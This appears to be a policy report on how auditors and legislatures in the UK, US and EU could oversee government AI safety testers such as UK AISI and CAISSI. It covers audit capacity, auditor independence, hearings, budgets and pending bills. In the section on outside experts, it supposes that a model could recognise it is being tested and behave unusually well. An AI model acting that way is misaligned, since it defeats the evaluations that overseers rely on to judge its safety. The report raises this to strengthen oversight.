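- a small number of case studies in 2026-27
- consistent methods in its priority audits from 2027 to 2029
- routine assurance of AI across government between 2030 and 2035

This is a sensible pace for auditing software in tax offices and hospitals, but much too slow for auditing UK AISI. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, then by January 2030 models could complete tasks more than 200 times as long as they can now. The trend may not last, but the NAO would be unwise to plan on it stopping.

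The NAO could audit UK AISI sooner without speeding up the whole programme, because one audit needs only a small team with the right knowledge rather than a trained workforce. The NAO has planned its timetable around AI-enabled public services, so someone would have to decide that an audit of AI testers deserves its own team.

### What outside experts can and can't supply

An auditor can fill some gaps with outside experts, as the GAO did for pathogen regulation. The GAO also convened a panel on AI and privacy, according to HSToday's *GAO*. The experts identified the main risks, and the GAO found that OMB's guidance to agencies did not fully address them. A panel is well suited to this kind of task because its members can list risks without agreeing on how serious each one is.

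A disputed test result is harder to judge. Suppose three experts say that UK AISI's evaluation of a model was sound, and two say that the model had recognised the test and behaved unusually well. The auditor should not just side with the majority, because the two may have noticed something the three missed. Someone on the auditor's own staff has to read the transcripts, follow both arguments and ask for another test if necessary.

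An audit office therefore needs at least a few people who have tested advanced models themselves. These staff would choose the experts, write the questions and notice when an answer made no sense. The office could recruit them from universities or independent testing groups, or from AI companies if it dealt carefully with conflicts of interest.

Many of the government's experts on testing AI work at UK AISI, so the NAO could ask the institute for advice when auditing a hospital's software, but not when auditing the institute itself. Audit offices in several countries face the same shortage of experts. They could share a small team, although each government would have to agree to let foreign auditors see sensitive results.

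### Whether the auditors themselves are secure

A government can also weaken an audit by putting pressure on the auditor. American inspectors general are the most exposed to this. In 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 at once, out of about 70 by the Niskanen Center's count. After those dismissals, the Commerce Department's inspector general might hesitate to criticise the White House's role in CAISI, and nobody outside the office would know which questions it had not asked.

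The GAO has better protection, since only Congress can remove its head, the Comptroller General. However, the president nominates the Comptroller General, and the GAO currently has only an acting head. By law, a bipartisan panel must recommend at least three candidates. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that this process broke down in November 2026. *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026) reports that members had 24 hours to find candidates, while the previous search took a congressional commission more than a year. Leading Democrats called the process a "sham".

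President Trump then nominated Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official. If confirmed, Ueland would lead GAO for 15 years, and the office has challenged the administration's spending and workforce decisions (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). A Senate committee had advanced the nomination by 1 December, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, was keeping it out of a vote on a large group of nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*). Democrats are due to take control of the Senate in the new Congress, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a bipartisan selection (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

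The nomination matters for AI because the Comptroller General decides whether to sue for records. OMB is one of the two offices that declined to meet the GAO in 2025, and its director can block some of the GAO's lawsuits. If the Senate confirms Ueland, he may have to decide whether to sue former colleagues. His previous job does not prove that he would be lenient with them. He would know OMB's methods well, and the president could not dismiss him for suing. But if he were reluctant to sue, Congress could have to rely on him until the 2040s.

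Congress also controls the GAO's money. The savings the GAO reported for fiscal year 2025 imply a budget of about $920 million. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its funding by roughly half, but Congress did not enact the cut. The GAO says that for several years, including in its 2027 budget request, it has prioritized hiring people with scientific and technical skills. A large cut would make it harder to recruit the few people who could judge CAISI's tests, since AI companies also want them.

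Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General is more secure. The holder serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only if both Houses of Parliament request it, according to the profile *National Audit Office*. The Public Accounts Commission, a group of MPs separate from the Public Accounts Committee, sets the NAO's budget, so ministers cannot cut it on their own after a critical report.

Legislators can check whether an auditor is still willing to use its powers. Each year they could ask the GAO how many formal letters it sent to agencies that withheld records, how many refusals it reported to Congress and how many lawsuits it considered. A low count may only mean that agencies cooperated. But if auditors keep reporting that officials withhold records, and the Comptroller General never sends a formal letter, Congress should ask why.

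## What can legislatures do beyond commissioning audits?

Legislators can question an AI safety body themselves, control its budget and write duties into the law that governs it. These tools are often quicker than an audit, which took the GAO 15 months in the case of the regulator of pathogen laboratories. But most legislators know much less about AI than the officials they question, so they need to choose tools and questions that don't depend on winning a technical argument.

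### What each tool can reveal

A public hearing can get a senior official to admit something on the record. For example, the science department's top official conceded to the Public Accounts Committee that online safety had no good baseline. Hearings are a poor way to settle technical facts, because each legislator has only a few minutes and a confident witness can easily use them up. The prospect of a hearing can also change a regulator's behaviour. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024), by the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, reports that Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of Ofcom, said the regulator's annual sessions with MPs had affected its business plan.

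Written questions are better for numbers and dates. "How many evaluations did the institute finish last year, and how many of them has it not published?" is much harder to dodge than a broad question. In February 2026, for example, an MP asked a broad question about risk modelling, and the AI minister replied by describing UK AISI's purpose.

Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. They can subpoena companies as well as agencies, so a committee could demand test records that the GAO usually has no right to see. But subpoenas can be hard to enforce. If an official refuses, the committee can refer the case to the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration, or go to court, which may take years. British select committees can also send for people and papers, but they have no reliable way to punish a refusal.

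Legislators can compare a body's funding with its work each year when they approve its budget. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told House members that CAISI, now CAISSI, would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte said it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is about ten times its present allocation. Legislators could ask the centre how many models it could test, and how thoroughly, with $10 million, $28 million or $100 million. They could also withhold part of the money until they receive a missing report, but if the White House had blocked the report, the cut would mostly hurt the testers.

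The Senate confirms the head of NIST but not the director of CAISI. A June 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, would write the centre into law and have the commerce secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If the Senate had to confirm the director, senators could ask a nominee under oath what they would do if told to hold back a bad result about an American model. But confirmation can take months, and the centre lost two directors between April and July 2026, so requiring it might have left the centre without a director for most of the year.

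Britain has a quicker method, the pre-appointment hearing. A select committee questions the government's preferred candidate and gives an opinion, but it has no veto. The Lords committee wanted ministers to agree to such a hearing for the chair or chief executive of any regulator if a select committee asked for one. It also wanted to require ministers to explain publicly why they had appointed anyone the select committee had not endorsed. Ministers could extend these hearings to UK AISI without a new law.

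A select committee can put its own experts inside a regulator. The House of Commons Treasury Committee did this in 2011 and 2013, when the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, was writing reports on the failures of two banks, RBS and HBOS. The committee's advisers worked in the regulator's offices, saw the relevant papers, spoke to staff and read drafts. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the committee, later argued that they had considerably influenced the reports, though he was judging his own idea. The advisers could follow up an evasive answer the next morning instead of waiting for another hearing. Two advisers with security clearance and experience of testing models could do the same at UK AISI.

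### Duties written into law

A legislature can also require a body to report on its work, undergo a review by a fixed date, or close unless the legislature renews it. How a legislature writes these requirements matters, as Britain's Growth Duty shows. Since 2017 the duty has required dozens of regulators to consider economic growth in their decisions. An act of 2016 let ministers order those regulators to publish yearly performance reports, but no minister ever used the power, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026). In 2024 the business department tried a voluntary reporting form instead, and only 18 of 60 regulators completed it.

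A statute for an AI safety body should itself impose the reporting duty and specify the report's due date, its contents and the committee that receives it. If the statute only lets a minister demand a report, the minister may choose not to ask for one.

A sunset clause, under which a body or power expires on a set date, guarantees that legislators will look at it again, but it is a risky way to review a safety regulator. If the regulator were due to expire at the end of 2030 and Congress were deadlocked that year, it could disappear even if most members wanted to keep it. Experienced staff might start leaving in 2029, and a company under investigation would have a reason to stall. It would be safer to set a review date and let the regulator continue by default.

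### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative, looking for problems. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain to the agency, the courts or the legislature. Legislators step in in response to those complaints.

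McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress did little patrolling because it sensibly preferred alarms, not because it neglected oversight, as critics had claimed. Patrolling wastes legislators' time on decisions that bother nobody, and because it covers only a sample, it may miss violations that the people harmed would have reported. With alarms, other people do most of the watching, and legislators can take credit for helping those who complain.

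This is a good argument for an agency that pays pensions, because a pensioner whose payment doesn't arrive will notice, know which agency to blame and have reason to complain. It is weaker for AI safety. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped the attacker, let alone that government testers had overlooked the weakness in that model. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, the first alarm may come after thousands of deaths.

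The alarms are also more likely to expose excessive strictness than excessive leniency. Suppose an AI regulator makes 20 wrong decisions, 10 too strict and 10 too lenient. Companies complain about 9 of the strict ones because these lose them money, but outsiders discover and report only 1 of the lenient ones. The legislature hears ten complaints, nine of them about excessive strictness, and could reasonably conclude that the regulator should be more lenient, even though its mistakes were evenly divided.

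Legislatures can make it easier for people to report regulators' mistakes. The Great American AI Act draft included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper, and whistleblowers are among the few people who could report that a regulator had mistakenly been too lenient. But people can only report mistakes they know about, so AI safety also needs routine checks that don't depend on reports.

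A legislative committee can find poor work without checking every evaluation. Suppose a regulator finishes 30 evaluations a year, 6 of which are poor, and the committee's advisers examine 4 at random. They have about a 61% chance of picking at least one poor evaluation in a year, and about a 94% chance over three years if the quality doesn't improve. The advisers would still need enough skill to recognise a poor evaluation.

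### Congress's questions about CAISSI

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. This fire-alarm oversight worked fairly well because researchers and businesses that had used the centre's reports could see that something had changed, and former staff talked to journalists. Members of both parties have raised the matter, including Senator Budd and Representative Khanna in letters to the administration.

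A missing report is unusually easy to notice, though. If the centre had kept publishing but cut its testing of each model from four weeks to four days, its reports might have looked much the same to outsiders.

The administration also doesn't have to answer letters fully. If Congress asks only why the centre stopped publishing, an official can reply that national security requires care. Congress would learn more by requesting the kind of register an auditor would want, listing every finished evaluation and who decided whether to publish it. A committee could receive the register in confidence. If the administration refused to provide it, the committee would have a specific document to subpoena.

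### The proposal for an Office for Regulatory Performance

Britain has debated whether Parliament needs a permanent body to monitor regulators. In February 2024 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee concluded that Parliament's scrutiny of them was mostly reactive. The committee had examined seven of the country's roughly 90 regulators in three years, and at that rate it would need almost 40 years to examine them all. Draft research by the Institute for Government, a think tank, found that from 2020 to 2023 select committees never called 36 of 116 statutory regulators to give evidence.

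Later figures from the National Audit Office also show uneven attention. Five regulators accounted for 38% of the 1,084 appearances that regulators made before select committees between 2013 and 2025. One of the five was the tax authority, which has some regulatory duties, but many of its appearances were presumably about tax.

The NAO could not fill the gap without much more money. Its head, Gareth Davies, told the Lords committee that it lacked the resources to audit every major regulator every three years. Julia Black, a law professor, argued that its remit was also unsuitable, because value for money is only part of a regulator's performance and the NAO has to cover the whole of government.

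The committee therefore proposed an Office for Regulatory Performance. Like the NAO, it would be an independent statutory body, answerable to Parliament and funded from Parliament's budget. Its specialist staff would routinely review regulators and publish reports for select committees to use in hearings. In a Lords debate that September, the committee's former chair, Lord Hollick, said that each regulator should get an annual report card (Hansard, *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)*, 2024).

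There were several objections:

- Meg Hillier, then chair of the Public Accounts Committee, agreed that there was a gap but feared that other committees would stop thinking of regulators as their job.
- Charles Randell, a former chair of the Financial Conduct Authority, doubted that one more layer of accountability would improve a regulator that already had so many.
- Bishop (2024), in *House of Lords report provides clear direction for regulatory reform*, warned that the office might duplicate the NAO's work. She also pointed out that it would add most value by examining neglected regulators, but that the committees responsible might not care about its findings.

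Bishop's point about neglected regulators is the hardest to answer, since a report that no committee takes up has little effect. But committee members may ignore some regulators because they have nothing to start from. A report card showing three clear failures would make a hearing much easier to prepare.

The government did not adopt the idea. The Conservative government offered reforms that needed no legislation in May 2024 and lost power two months later. That September the Labour minister, Baroness Jones, said her government would consider the issues afresh. But its planned Regulatory Innovation Office would not be the independent body the committee wanted, according to Hansard's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024).

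The committee's case for a new office is weaker for AI safety than for regulators in general. The committee's main problem was that no group of legislators could keep up with 90 regulators, but a committee monitoring UK AISI would have only one body to watch. It would need a few advisers who understood AI testing and a commitment to check every year, even when nothing had gone wrong.

### Reviews by ministers instead of Parliament

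Britain did get regular performance reviews, but ministers run them. In its March 2025 Action Plan, the government told departments to formalise reviews of the regulators they sponsor. In October it published a dashboard of performance indicators for 17 "key regulators", which do not include UK AISI. All the key regulators had had a first review by July 2026, and ministers planned to hold reviews twice a year from then on, according to the UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026).

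This is much more systematic than what existed in 2024. But many of the indicators measure how fast a regulator handles applications or enquiries, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Time is money* (2026). The Civil Aviation Authority, for instance, aims to process 90% of correct applications for a commercial pilot's licence within ten working days. Almost all the regulators have more than ten indicators, and two have more than 50, so a weak result on something important could easily go unnoticed.

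The reviewers also have a conflict of interest. Black told the committee that some departments may be too involved in regulation to judge it independently, and called for Parliament to play a larger role. Ministers who had pressed an AI safety body to approve a model quickly would be badly placed to criticise that body for missing a flaw.

The reviews are also part of a campaign for economic growth. The government plans a Regulating for Growth Bill that would require regulators to support growth alongside their main duties. The Public Accounts Committee's *Regulating for growth* (June 2026) found that neither department in charge had clearly defined the growth it wanted or given regulators adequate guidance on how much risk to accept. Reviewers taking this approach might mark down a future AI regulator for delaying a release even though no one had decided how much risk would justify the delay.

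Reviews would not necessarily focus on safety if Parliament took them over. The Lords committee's own 2026 inquiry was about growth, and it mainly advised regulators to work faster. Someone would still have to state the regulator's purpose in writing, whoever conducted the reviews.

### What the Senate's CAISI bill would require

The most detailed legislative text on CAISSI is S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it in February, and the Great American AI Act draft incorporated its text. S. 3952 would give the centre, under its earlier name, a permanent legal basis and a mission to help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, but it would not add enforcement powers.

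The bill contains many reports and audits:

| Subject | Who would assess it | What they would cover |
|---|---|---|
| The centre's consortium of outside experts | NIST's director, every year | What its members contributed |
| A programme of facilities for testing AI | Senior commerce and energy officials, within three years of its start | Whether it encouraged collaboration and the use of AI |
| Regulation of AI | GAO, within one year | Laws and rules that hold back innovation |
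| Prize competitions | GAO | Whether the inventions would have appeared without the prizes, and at what cost |
| Temporary fellows | Each agency's inspector general, every year | How many there are, who pays them and what they do |

None of these would show whether the centre's assessments of AI models are any good. Its annual report to Congress would describe the consortium's contributions, not test results, and the officials in charge of the testing facilities would evaluate their own programme.

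The audit of temporary fellows would be the most useful for checking independence. The bill defines fellows broadly, as anyone who works for an agency without being a federal employee. If an AI company were paying a fellow who helped test its models, the inspector general would have to report it, and the responsible committees would receive the findings within 30 days.

The GAO would also have to ask what would have happened without the prize competitions and whether they were worth the money. An auditor should ask the same questions about an AI safety body. Congress could add a similar clause requiring the GAO to determine which flaws the centre found that companies would have missed, and how much it cost to find them.

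The bill's confidentiality clause could make such an audit harder. If a company voluntarily gives the centre material it considers confidential, access "shall be limited to the private sector person and the Center". The company alone decides what is confidential. Its lawyers could argue that the clause is one of the statutory exemptions that stop the GAO from suing for a record. The GAO could reply that the clause does not mention the Comptroller General.

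Read strictly, the clause would also stop the centre from showing the material to a congressional committee or the National Security Agency, although NIST could share summaries that did not identify the company. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence to state that the clause does not limit access by the GAO, the inspector general or the committees responsible. The GAO's duty of confidentiality would still protect the companies.

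### Bills to create an American regulator

Other proposals would go beyond a voluntary centre. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

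Those audits would examine companies, but they could also help an auditor of the regulator by showing which dangers the regulator had known about and when. However, private auditors may go easy on the developers that hire them. According to Capitol Releases, one supporter, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers who are held accountable for real-world results. Competition could equally reward the most lenient verifier, so the regulator would have to repeat some of the audits itself, and the GAO could check whether it did.

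The July version would also have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The federal regulator's competence would then have mattered more, because states could not have made their own rules on those subjects if it had neglected them.

By early December Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Auditing the regulator would raise different problems under each proposal.

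| Proposal | What it would do | What an auditor of the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Set no binding federal safety standards | The regulator's own written test for when to block a model, dated before it makes its first decision |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before an advanced model's release | The reasons for every approval as well as every refusal, to compare with flaws that emerge later |
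| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators inside AI companies | A record of what the evaluators reported and whether managers overruled them |

Evaluators who work inside a company would see far more than visiting evaluators do, but they might come to think like the company's staff. Congress could require them to change companies every year or two. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which would give the GAO time for a preparedness audit.

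### Review clauses in Europe and the missing British bill

The EU already requires a review of its regulator by law. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission must evaluate the EU AI Office by 2 August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and resources, and report to the European Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2031, the Commission must also assess how well the Act has been enforced and, if appropriate, propose changes, which could include creating a separate EU agency.

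The 2028 date is sensible, since the office will have had its main enforcement powers for two years by then. But the office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be judging itself. It could truthfully report that the office needs more staff and say little about whether the existing staff tested models well. The European Parliament could ask the European Court of Auditors to publish an audit before the Commission reports. The Court chooses its own subjects and might decline, but a request in 2026 would give it time to plan the audit.

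Britain has no such clause because it has no AI safety statute. In the September 2024 debate, Baroness Jones said the government would introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, a parliamentary committee was still calling for an AI bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

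Parliament could ask for some of the same things without a statute. The committee responsible could invite UK AISI to give evidence every autumn and could publish a list of the figures it expects, such as how many models were tested before release and how many reported flaws are still open. The institute could refuse, but it would have to explain why.

### When scrutiny becomes partisan

Scrutiny by legislators depends partly on who is in power, because many politicians read a document differently once the other side is responsible for it. In the Lords debate of September 2024, an opposition spokesman joked that he had picked up the government's response to the watchdogs report expecting to find it "full of holes", then realised that he had written it himself as a minister a few months earlier (Hansard, *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report) Debate*, 2024).

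This could seriously damage an AI safety body. If one party treats its findings as an attack on American companies and the other treats every delay as a cover-up, its staff will learn to write reports that neither side can quote. Companies could also lobby the friendlier party to cut the body's budget if it criticises them.

CAISSI has mostly avoided this so far. Both parties have complained about the limits on its publications and supported the bills to put it into law. Avoiding it may get harder in January, when Democrats are due to take control of the Senate and its committees' subpoena power. They will have good reasons to demand records of the White House's role in the centre. A fair inquiry would also cover the period before President Trump returned to office, including whether the original institute's tests were any good.

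Partisanship is also useful, because the opposition has the strongest motive to look for failures that the government would prefer to ignore, and removing it would weaken oversight. A committee can control its members' questions more easily than their motives. The chair and the senior member of the minority could agree on a list of questions, choose technical advisers together and have those advisers randomly select which evaluations to examine. Neither party could then select only the cases that embarrassed the other. If the committee kept the same questions after a change of government, it could also compare the answers from year to year.
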